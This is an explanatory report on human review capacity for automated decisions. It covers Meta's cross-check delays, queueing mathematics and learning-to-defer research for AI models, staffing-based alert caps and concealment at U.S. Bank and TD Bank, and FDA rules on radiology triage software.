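Newspaper reports in 2021 about special treatment for famous users led Meta to ask for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that decisions about listed accounts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta's target for the regional team's review had been 12 to 120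 hours, depending on how serious the violation might be.

These delays removed much of the benefit of review, because people see most posts soon after they appear. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that users viewed the video 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog, which it told the Board consisted of posts it considered likely to be low severity. The Board pointed to this case as evidence that serious posts waited too.

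The order of reviews also favoured leaving posts up. After the first finding that a listed user's post broke the rules, up to four more reviews could follow, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer found the post acceptable. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of posts that break the rules, independently of the others. Two reviews would then leave 19% of such posts up, and four would leave 34%. The process also protects harmless posts, because if each reviewer wrongly condemns 20% of them, only 4% will fail two reviews in a row.

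In 2021 Meta added a second route, open to every user. Software ranked posts awaiting removal by the chance that the removal was a mistake, the severity of the penalty, the likely audience, and the sensitivity of the topic and the account. This is close to ranking by expected loss. Reviewers found that about 80% of the posts they checked through this route in early 2022 broke no rule, and about 70% that spring. For listed accounts, the share ranged from 30% to 90%.

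But reviewers had to deal with the listed accounts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta removed it without the extra review. Most of the posts that reviewers did reach were harmless, so Meta was probably removing many other harmless posts even though its software had identified their removal as a likely mistake.

### Do powerful people get better review?

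The Oversight Board's figures suggest that Meta's cross-check lists favored users in the markets where it earned the most per user. Those markets, the United States and Canada, had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. A Meta team enrolled eligible government officials, and some businesses could qualify through a spending or revenue test, but Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders. Listed users were guaranteed a reviewer who could apply exceptions to the rules, for example for newsworthy posts. At the time, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement reached such a reviewer through cross-check.

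Meta argued in its defence that a mistake about a large account affects many more people. Wrongly removing a health agency's warning during a flood does more harm than wrongly removing a holiday photo. The Board partly accepted this argument, agreeing that lists could protect speech of public importance. But a large audience also increases the harm from leaving up a post that breaks the rules. An expected-loss calculation would count both harms, and might justify hiding a famous account's dangerous post while reviewers looked at it. Meta told the Board that, for business reasons, it generally gave more weight to avoiding wrongful removals.

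The Board also found no sign that Meta measured whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta judged the program by how often reviewers reversed the first decision, but a reversal doesn't show which decision was right.

Meta has since changed parts of the program. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says Meta reported clearing the backlog for listed accounts. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% shorter than in the previous half-year. In its reply to the Board's recommendations, Meta said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they waited for review and agreed to look at other ways of treating posts in the queue.

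In 2025 Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. Turner (2025) writes in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that one result was more investment in a system that has several reviewers vote on a case. The system sets the number of reviews partly by the case's views and potential for harm, so a post can get extra attention even if it doesn't come from a listed account.

Lists can also leave out accounts that need protection. On 17 October 2026, Instagram took down the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. Meta said very frequent posting had triggered an automated system by mistake. Three days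 later, the Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why cross-check hadn't covered the movement's accounts. A rule based on the size of the audience and the severity of the penalty might have sent the case to a person without anyone having to list the account beforehand.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

A ranking by expected loss depends on whose losses it includes. If the insurer counts only its own money, wrongly paying 5,000 for an operation is a large loss, while wrongly refusing to pay costs it nothing unless the patient appeals. Reviewers would then spend their time on payments, and wrongful refusals would go unreviewed. If the insurer also counts the patient's suffering, refusals may rank above payments, even though the software's probabilities haven't changed.

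Meta's measure of harm had a similar problem, because Meta gave its highest severity label to accounts where a mistake might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Oversight Board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect important voices, which was the purpose Meta had claimed for it.

One reply is that using a plain confidence threshold also involves a judgement about harm, since it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Putting a number on each harm at least lets other people dispute it. Another reply is that the organisation doesn't have to choose the numbers alone. California's legislature, for example, in effect decided for insurers that wrongful refusals are serious enough to require a clinician, whatever those refusals cost the insurer.

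Openness about the criteria would help too, but it carries risks. Meta agreed to separate business partners from users listed for human rights reasons where it could, though it said the distinction was often unclear. It refused to publish its detailed criteria or let users apply for a place on the lists, because people might use either to manipulate the system. This objection is weaker for data on results. The Board had asked Meta to report how many views posts collected during extra review before reviewers found that they broke the rules. That figure would show how much harm the delays caused without revealing how to get on a list, but Meta declined to publish it.

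## How many cases can a team of reviewers take?

A backlog like the one on Meta's lists forms when cases arrive faster than reviewers can complete them. Suppose the insurer employs 15 reviewers and each completes 35 claims a day. Together they can review 525 claims a day, so if 10,000 claims come in daily, a deferral rate that stays above 5.25% will create a backlog.

Suppose N cases arrive each day, the system defers a share d of them to reviewers, and the reviewers can complete K. If dN is larger than K, the backlog grows by dN − K cases every day. The system can therefore defer at most a share K/N of cases without the backlog growing.

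The insurer's 500 deferrals a day are below this ceiling. But if one reviewer leaves, the other 14 can complete only 490 a day, and the backlog grows by 10 claims a day. This may go unnoticed at first, but after 49 working days the backlog equals a full day's work for the team.

The ceiling rules out some choices that looked cheapest. When an error cost 100 and a review cost 5, the cheapest option was to review 2,000 claims a day, which would take at least 58 reviewers. Checking 100 random claims a day on top of the 500 deferrals would also be too much, since the team has time for only 25 more. An organisation can always get under the ceiling by deferring fewer cases, as U.S. Bank did when it capped its money-laundering alerts to suit its staffing, but then more of the software's errors go unreviewed.

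Each stage that a deferred case passes through has its own limit on how fast it can handle cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of an identity check before the review. If submissions arrive faster than staff can check identities, a second queue forms ahead of the one for review. The insurer would have the same problem if its reviewers needed engineers' reports faster than the engineers could write them.

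### Why a team needs spare time

A team can stay under its ceiling and still have a long queue, because claims arrive unevenly, some take much longer than others, and reviewers can't save idle time for a later rush. The wait depends mainly on utilisation, the rate at which cases reach reviewers divided by the rate at which reviewers can complete them. The insurer's utilisation is 500/525, or about 95%.

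A. K. Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen telephone company, solved this problem for phone calls in 1917. Suppose λ cases arrive each hour and each of c reviewers can complete μ an hour. Let a = λ/μ, which is the average number of reviewers at work, so that utilisation is ρ = a/c. The chance that a new case has to wait, known as Erlang C, is

C = X / (X + Σ aᵏ/k!), where X = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ))

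and the sum runs over k from 0 to c − 1. The mean wait is C / (cμ − λ).

The insurer's 500 claims arrive over a seven-hour day, or 71.4 an hour. Each reviewer completes 5 claims an hour, and the team can complete 75, which is 3.6 more than arrive. About 80% of claims have to wait, and the mean wait across all claims is 0.80/3.6 hours, or about 13 minutes.

| Deferrals a day | Utilisation | Mean wait | Claims waiting, on average | Claims that wait over 30 minutes |
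|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 86% | 3 minutes | 3 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 95% | 13 minutes | 16 | 13% |
| 515 | 98% | 38 minutes | 47 | 45% |
| 520 | 99% | 80 minutes | 100 | 67% |

Going from 500 deferrals a day to 515 adds only 3% to the work but nearly triples the wait.

John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, a result known as Little's law. At 71.4 claims an hour and a wait of 0.22 hours, about 16 claims are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* uses the law in reverse, dividing the backlog by the completion rate to get the wait. If 150 claims are in the queue and the team completes 75 an hour, a manager can tell a new claimant to expect a wait of about two hours.

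Many organisations promise a service level, which is a limit on the wait for all or most cases. With 500 deferrals a day, the insurer would narrowly miss a promise to start nine in ten reviews within half an hour. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same mathematics to actions that need a person's approval. It treats review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still reverse the action, and it refuses the action if no one can respond in that time. Comparing the average wait with a limit isn't strict enough, because many cases wait longer than average. If the insurer's limit were 15 minutes, its mean wait of 13 would pass, but about a third of its claims would still wait too long.

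### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that claims arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that any free reviewer can take the next one. It also assumes a particular spread of review times, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The waits in the table include only working hours, so a claim that arrives just before closing time may also wait overnight. They are also long-run averages. At 515 deferrals a day, if the queue starts empty, the wait takes a couple of weeks to reach the 38-minute average.

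In practice, claims rarely arrive so steadily. If 300 of the day's 500 claims arrive in the first three hours, when the team can complete 225, 75 claims are waiting at the end of the third hour and a new one will wait an hour. If a hailstorm adds 500 deferrals in one day, the team has spare capacity for only 25 of them a day, so the backlog lasts 20 working days.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a simpler formula that shows how much variation matters. It treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer:

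mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s.

Here s is the team's average time per case, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The insurer's team completes a claim every 0.8 minutes, and v is 1 under Erlang's assumptions, so the formula gives 20 × 1 × 0.8, or 16 minutes, slightly more than Erlang's 13. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, v would be 0 and the wait would fall to 8 minutes. If a few very long reviews raised v to 3, the wait would be 32 minutes. For irregular arrivals, a standard approximation replaces the 1 added to v in the formula with a similar measure of how much the gaps between arrivals vary. If that measure is 4 and v is 1, the wait is 40 minutes.

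A tool that shortens the average review can therefore lengthen the queue if it also makes a few cases take very long. Bartolucci and Vivo are concerned with AI drafts that look finished but contain mistakes, which the same people have to fix later. Suppose 4% of the claims that the insurer's reviewers complete come back and take an hour each to correct. The average claim then takes 14.4 minutes instead of 12, even though each first review is as quick as before. The team's capacity drops from 525 claims a day to about 437, which is too few to keep up with 500 deferrals.

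Large organisations often simulate their queues instead of relying on formulas. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook replays past review work to test a staffing change before making it. In one example, moving a group of posts to reviewers in Texas would have raised the work there from 1,601 hours to 1,653, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. Utilisation would have risen from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from joining the queue to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22.

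The team built a simulator because Facebook's queues don't meet the textbook assumptions. The number of posts and reviewers changes through the day, posts move between queues or return for another review, and each reviewer can handle only certain languages and topics. Capacity is also difficult to measure, because reviewers' logged-in hours include time when they aren't reviewing.

### Why a fixed price per review is wrong

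Chow's rule compares the expected cost of an error with R, a fixed cost of review. If R covers only the reviewer's pay, it omits the delay that each deferred claim causes for the claims queued behind it.

The table shows how large this omission can be. At 500 deferrals a day, claims wait about 112 hours in total, and at 515 they wait about 330. Each of the 15 extra claims therefore adds nearly 15 hours of waiting, most of it for other claims. If an hour's wait costs 1 and a review costs 5, one more deferral costs about 20 in total. If an error costs 100, the insurer should then defer only claims with an error probability above 20%, not 5%. Between 450 and 500 deferrals a day, an extra claim adds less than 2 hours, so the right cut-off is about 7%.

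The penalty a system assigns to deferring a case should also vary over the day, because a deferral during a rush delays every case that joins the queue until the rush is over, while a deferral at a quiet time delays no other cases.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a limited group of experts. The paper, from October 2026, shows that the model should defer when

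E × (1 − h) > M(t, b).

E is the cost of a wrong answer and h is the model's accuracy at the current confidence level, so the left side is the expected cost of keeping the case. M, the marginal cost of deferring at time t with b cases waiting, is the review fee plus the increase in expected future costs from having one more case in the queue. This is Chow's rule with M in place of R.

In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. A question arrived every round, but the experts finished one in only 35% of rounds. If the only penalty for deferring were the 0.25 for a review, the model would defer whenever its accuracy was below 75%. With the waiting penalty included, the cut-off was at most about 69% and fell as the queue grew. The queue was full at eight waiting cases, and the model then had to answer every question itself.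 The time left also mattered, because the test ended after a set number of rounds and a deferral in the last round couldn't hold up any later question.

### Learning the cut-off while the queue is running

The policy depends on h, the accuracy at each confidence level, which a new system has to estimate. Because of the selective feedback described earlier, it can do so only from the cases that experts review, and the queue delays those reviews. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm, KL-PBD, which handles each new question as follows.

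1. For each confidence level, find the share of reviewed answers that were right.
2. Replace that share with the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible. With no reviews, this is zero.
3. Compute the cut-off for the current time and backlog as if these low estimates were correct.
4. Defer the question if the estimate for its confidence level is below the cut-off.

The second step uses low estimates of the model's accuracy because the model may answer its first few questions at some confidence level correctly by luck. A system that uses the observed share of correct answers may then stop deferring at that level, and would never get the reviews that could reveal the error. The low estimates make the system defer more while it has little data, but the cut-off in the third step keeps this from overloading the experts.

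The researchers measured regret, which is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start. They proved that in the worst case regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions only about doubles it. They also proved that no method can do much better.

They then tested the algorithm on two collections of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. Two small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. On the mathematics problems, treating this score as the true accuracy worked about as well as learning. It worked badly on the medical questions, because the score was a poor indicator of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Trusting the score on these questions led to 20 to 65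 times as much regret as a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, which had the lowest regret in all six tests.

These ratios compare extra costs, so the difference in total cost is smaller. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse whenever questions had to wait. The answers came from real language models, but the queue was simulated and the experts were always right. The simulation also made every question equally quick to review, but questions that are hard for a model may take people longer.

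### What to do when the software gets worse

A backlog is a reason to send reviewers fewer cases, but it can coincide with a drop in the software's reliability, which is a reason to send more. Both might happen after a hailstorm, for example.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system that switches between reliable and unreliable periods. It shows that the best policy defers fewer cases to reviewers as their queue grows. It is less clear whether the system should defer more in an unreliable period. Errors do more harm then, but the system can also expect many deferrals, which makes each place in the queue more valuable. The paper's proof that the system should defer more relies on the assumption that the increase in harm from errors is the larger effect.

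They also find a load beyond which no policy works. Suppose the insurer needs at least 450 reviews a day to keep errors within its limit when the software is reliable, and 900 when it isn't. If the software is unreliable 10% of the time, the average requirement is 495 a day, which is within the team's capacity of 525. At 20% it is 540, which exceeds capacity, so the insurer has to accept more errors, hire people or turn claims away. Waits can still be long when the average is below capacity, because each unreliable day would add 375 claims to the backlog and clearing them would take five reliable days.

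Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation team to compare three policies.

| Policy | Severe errors | Cases in the queue, on average | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 40.85% | 0.22 | 58.37 |
| Adjusts to the queue | 4.65% | 5.78 | 27.00 |
| Adjusts to the queue and reliability | 2.54% | 6.14 | 26.05 |

Taking reliability into account nearly halved the rate of severe errors but reduced the total cost by only about 4%. The much larger advantage over the fixed threshold is doubtful, because that policy left the five simulated reviewers idle nearly all the time. They had an average of 0.22 cases between them, including those in progress. A fixed threshold that kept them reasonably busy would probably have done much better. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers completing 1.2 a minute each can complete only 6.

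In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to keep total delay down responds to a congested queue by checking fewer of the AI's outputs and spending less time on each. This is a theoretical prediction, but it suggests that an organisation could keep waits short during a rush without realising that its reviews had become less thorough.

### Choosing which cases to admit and which to review next

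When several kinds of case share one team, the system has to decide which cases enter the queue and which one a free reviewer should take next. Changing the order shortens the wait for some cases and lengthens it for others, as triage devices do in radiology, but it doesn't add capacity.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model both which posts to send to reviewers and which to review first. The software initially keeps or removes each post, and a reviewer can later reverse that decision. A review is worth more the longer people will go on viewing the post, and nothing once they have stopped. The system adds a post to the review queue when the expected harm from leaving the software's decision in place, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least the number of posts of the same kind already waiting. A free reviewer then gets a post of the kind with the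 highest product of queue length and review speed.

The researchers simulated two kinds of post and a workforce that shrank from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time. Their rule came close to the best achievable result, and five simpler policies did much worse. One of the five used advance knowledge of how arrivals and staffing would change but did not account for the actual queue.

A rule like this can still leave the software without the reviews it needs to learn which kinds of post are harmful. In another simulation, a version of the rule had to estimate how harmful each kind of post was. It selected no posts of one kind for review in 100,000 rounds, because the queue for the other kind was always longer. About 95% of the neglected posts were harmful, and the software went on leaving them up. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving one place in the queue for a post whose review would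 improve the software's estimates, and reviewing that post first. They assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the length of time people will keep viewing each post is known.

### Sharing cases among reviewers with different skills

The best rule for choosing among experts, described earlier, gives each case to the reviewer with the lowest expected loss. If one reviewer is better than everyone else on every case, that reviewer gets them all. Individual workload limits prevent this, but then assigning cases one at a time can increase the total expected loss. Suppose two reviewers can each take one more claim.

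| Chance of a correct decision | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Claim 2 | 94% | 60% |

If the insurer gives claim 1 to its best reviewer, A, then B has to take claim 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving claim 1 to B and claim 2 to A raises it to 1.84.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assigning fraud alerts to analysts in batches. The method estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then searches for the best overall assignment within each analyst's daily limit. Training requires only one analyst's decision on each past alert. Managers can change the limits daily without retraining, for example when people take time off.

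The test used synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and one model each taking about a tenth of the alerts. On average, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In five of six scenarios, it was clearly better than sending each alert to the highest-rated analyst who still had capacity. In the sixth, it was not clearly better than assigning alerts at random.

A batch method can't assign any cases until it has collected a batch. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes a method that assigns each case as it arrives. It subtracts a penalty for using each reviewer's time from that reviewer's estimated accuracy, then picks the reviewer with the highest result. In the example above, any penalty for A between 5 and 34 percentage points, with none for B, produces the better assignment.

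The system keeps a running count for each reviewer and multiplies it by a constant to set that reviewer's penalty. If a reviewer's target is 10% of cases, the count goes up by 0.9 with each case they get and down by 0.1 with each case that goes to someone else, but never below zero. A reviewer who has had more than their share therefore has a higher penalty and is less likely to get cases for a while.

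In tests on images, text and tables, this method did better than dividing the cases at random in the same proportions. Most of the "agents" were software, though one test used a person's recorded labels for noisy photographs. The system also received immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, which an insurer seldom gets. Assigning cases in batches of 100 gave a further small improvement, but cases had to wait for a batch to fill. The targets are long-run shares, so a reviewer could receive the right number of claims over a month but far too many in one morning.

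Matching cases to specialists makes cases wait longer, which these accuracy figures don't reflect. Suppose the insurer splits its 15 reviewers into three specialist teams of five and sends each a third of the 500 claims. Utilisation stays at 95%, but the mean wait rises from 13 minutes to about 45, because a free reviewer in one team can't help with a rush in another. The specialists would have to be faster or noticeably more accurate to make up for the longer wait.

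Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair to the best reviewers. Alves and colleagues warn that a system may send the hardest cases to the most skilled analysts, which would lower their measured accuracy. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare people on similar work and the system can detect changes in someone's skills.

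## Do organisations set review thresholds by risk or by staffing?

When reviewers can't keep up, an organisation can hire more of them or send them fewer cases. U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, sent fewer from 2009 to 2014 by capping its money-laundering alerts according to how many investigators it had. Its parent company admitted this to prosecutors in 2018.

US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. At a large bank, software raises alerts about unusual activity, and an investigator decides whether to file a report on each one. An alert is therefore a deferral, but the system defers the cases with the highest scores, because the score measures suspicion rather than confidence.

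### How the cap worked

The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on the U.S. Bank case describes the bank's two monitoring tools. The first, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than picking a score that marked a certain level of risk and investigating everything above it. The number of alerts fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing.

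The second tool was a set of 22 rules, or "queries", that looked for specific signs of laundering. The bank capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. For some queries about wire transfers, staff used a "triage" process with no written procedure to choose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report listed over 57,000 customers, some perhaps more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

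Capping the number of alerts hides a shortage of staff. Suppose a hailstorm doubles the insurer's low-confidence claims from 500 a day to 1,000. If the insurer sends every claim below a confidence threshold of 0.90 to reviewers, the backlog grows by 475 claims a day and managers can see that they need help. If it caps reviews at 500 a day instead, the queue looks normal while the software decides the other 500 claims without human review.

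A score threshold can have the same effect as a cap. In 2012 a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered the bank to stop limiting Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank introduced a fixed score threshold, chosen to reproduce the old limit. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. The bank kept its caps on queries until 2014.

### What the bank's own tests found

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank did below-threshold testing on several queries. Investigators reviewed a sample of the alerts just under the cut-off and counted how many deserved a report. According to a December 2009 memo, 17 of 47 such items had led to a report. The memo gives the rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. If the bank picked the items at random, a true rate below about 24% is unlikely, even with a sample this small.

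In the year to November 2011, the rate was between 30% and 80% for the four queries the bank tested. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to handle the extra alerts. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

The bank re-examined old transactions after its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), took action in 2015. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) shows that the caps weren't the only cause.

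| Reason the bank had missed the activity | Late reports |
|---|---|
| Suppressed alerts | 1,528 |
| No monitoring of some money transfers at branches | 431 |
| Poor checks on high-risk customers and cash services | 162 |

Each of these reviews covered about six months, so they give only part of the total for the years of capping.

About 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the bank's earlier tests. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests sampled alerts just below the cut-offs of a few queries, where suspicious activity is likely to be most common, while the later reviews went much further below the cut-offs and covered other gaps too. Testing near a threshold helps a bank decide whether to lower it a little, but doesn't reliably show how much the system misses overall.

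The caps also differed in how much suspicious activity they left unreported. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2018) cites a consultant's estimate that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500. That is about one report for every 29 extra alerts. The bank's memos had justified the lower limit as a way to free investigators for queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. The reason was sensible, but the bank then capped the most active queries as well.

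### Who warned the bank, and what it hid

As early as 2005, the bank's internal documents described the alert limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and a risk to the bank. In a 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer wrote that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The bank expected to file 47% more reports that year than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. The officer asked the chief compliance officer for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators. In 2012 it had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

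An OCC examiner also repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the bank's monitoring on staff size. In 2008 and 2010, the bank had given the OCC documents that listed monthly alert targets and test results. But officials didn't disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts.

When the bank ended its below-threshold testing, the employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because the OCC might read them. The employee instead wrote that a "majority" of the suspicious customers found in testing would eventually cross the threshold anyway, although fewer than half had done so in the small sample used to support this claim.

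The chief compliance officer, who kept control of the programme after a promotion in 2010, told new managers that the OCC already knew about the bank's practices. In 2013 the same executive deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the bank's chief executive. The officer who wrote the 2009 memo also took part in the concealment and described the programme to a colleague as "smoke and mirrors" for the OCC.

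The caps came to light in 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of them. The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists the main penalties from February 2018. The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, including $75 million to the OCC, and the bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million. Prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years. The caps account for only part of the money, because one charge concerned the bank's failure to report the illegal lending business of a customer, Scott Tucker, in time.

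By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements, and 228 of its staff had duties that included investigating alerts.

### TD Bank's flat budget

In October 2024 TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty to offences that included conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts* describes a "flat cost paradigm", under which senior executives expected every department's budget to stay the same each year. The group spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%.

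U.S. Bank scored transactions and then limited the alerts. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank kept 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion, out of its monitoring software. These included domestic electronic payments between banks and most cheques, and many were low-risk.

TD Bank made these exclusions between about 2008 and 2011. The official documents don't establish that saving money was the original reason, but they link later decisions to cost. For example, in 2016 managers suspended work on special rules for high-risk customers for lack of resources, and in 2017 they suspended it again, partly because of cost. The bank added no new rules from 2014 to late 2022 but removed at least nine.

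FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that managers reviewing the list of high-risk countries approved only changes that kept the number of alerts the same or lowered it. Staff could therefore remove a country but not add one. For cash machine withdrawals, including every high-risk country would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%.

The software also applied unsuitable thresholds to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. Two rules for personal accounts flagged roughly $10,000 moving within five days, but Zelle customers could send at most $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever catch suspicious Zelle payments.

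Even with so little monitoring, TD Bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, a backlog FinCEN attributes largely to understaffing. TD Bank blamed old technology for its failure to update the rules, while FinCEN considers underinvestment and poor planning the root causes. The bank has admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account.

TD Bank also neglected below-threshold testing. In February 2018 prosecutors settled with another US bank, evidently U.S. Bank, partly over its decision to stop such tests. A senior TD Bank official assured an internal committee that the bank tested below the threshold of every rule, but it had effectively stopped doing so. From 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 rules.

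More testing of this kind would not have found TD Bank's largest gap, because it only examines payments that fall just below a threshold, and the payments in that gap never entered the software. To find them, the bank would have needed to check a random sample of all its payments, including those it had decided not to monitor.

### Is a threshold based on staffing always wrong?

Every team can review only so many cases, so every organisation has to leave some unreviewed. Setting the threshold by risk doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Chow proved that if the scores rank cases well, filling the team's time with the riskiest cases also leaves the fewest errors.

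A capacity-based threshold is easier to defend if the organisation measures errors in the cases it leaves unreviewed, reports them to those responsible, and uses the results to argue for more staff. Suppose the insurer's reviewers check 10 claims a day with confidence just above 0.90, and find 100 errors in 1,000 claims. Another reviewer could check 35 such claims a day and would catch 3.5 errors on average. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the extra reviewer would cost 175 a day and save 350. The insurer should hire one, and can keep testing to see whether to hire another.

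For several years, U.S. Bank measured what it was missing, and its staff asked for more investigators. But the bank hid the staffing limits from its regulator and stopped measuring when the results became awkward.

A bank also has less freedom than the insurer to accept errors to save money. The law requires it to report suspicious transactions and to employ enough people to find them. Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told banks that it considered staffing-based caps reckless. A bank could therefore break the law by employing too few investigators for its risks, even if it tests and discloses its cap.

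Staffing can also set the threshold in practice outside banking. At Meta, ordinary users' posts lost their extra review because no reviewer reached them in time. The Oversight Board documented that case, and investigators with access to internal messages uncovered the details at the two banks. Organisations have little reason to publish such records, so these cases can't show how common the practice is.

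### New rules and AI tools

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The main requirement, as quoted by the consultancy K2 Integrity, is to direct "more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities" and less toward lower-risk ones. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Under that rule, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. Both rules were still proposals in late October. In November FinCEN proposed changes to banks' customer checks, which the FDIC (2026), another bank regulator, said would give banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats.

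The requirement that K2 Integrity quotes covers how a bank divides its resources, but not how many investigators it needs. A bank could move people from low-risk to high-risk alerts and still have too few for both. It would also need to test low-risk cases periodically, since TD Bank's example shows how long an old decision about what to ignore can last.

FinCEN's proposal also includes steps to support the use of AI in this work, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), but this is not evidence that AI frees investigators' time. TD Bank's experience with new software, though not specifically AI, suggests that better monitoring can require more people. When the bank compared its old system with a replacement that covered more transactions, it estimated that it would have to almost triple its anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts.

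AI might offset some of this by closing false alerts, but the benefit would depend on how the bank used the time saved. Suppose software closes 600 of a bank's 1,000 monthly alerts, and 12 of the 600 should have led to reports. If investigators use the time to review 600 alerts from below the threshold, and 9% of them deserve a report, the bank gains 54 reports and loses 12. If it cuts staff instead, it loses the 12 and gains none. To know which figures apply, the bank would have to keep giving investigators a random sample of the alerts the software closed.

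## What happens when software reorders a list that people read in full?

At U.S. Bank and TD Bank, nobody read the alerts that the cut-offs left out. Radiologists who use triage software still read every scan, and the software changes only the order.

The scanner's images typically go to the software automatically, and a result comes back within minutes. If the software flags a possible urgent problem, such as a bleed in the brain, an alert appears on the radiologist's screen, often with a small preview image, and the scan may move up the reading list. Otherwise the scan stays in the list without a flag.

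### What US regulators allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first triage device in February 2018, for strokes caused by a blocked artery in the brain. FDA (2020) later published the order that made such software a separate category. Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software*, a page in a consultancy's database, reproduces the rules. A triage device may alert clinicians to a waiting urgent scan, but it may not mark a spot on the original image or remove a scan from the list. Normal reading remains the default for every scan. The maker must show that the triage is effective, for example that it shortens the time to review, and must warn users about situations in which the software may fail.

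Aidoc, an Israeli company with more of these clearances than any other, labels its preview images as for prioritisation only. In its summary of one device, published by FDA (2026), the company states that the software does not remove cases from the list or lower their priority. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, because when a radiologist reads a flagged scan first, every scan it overtakes waits longer.

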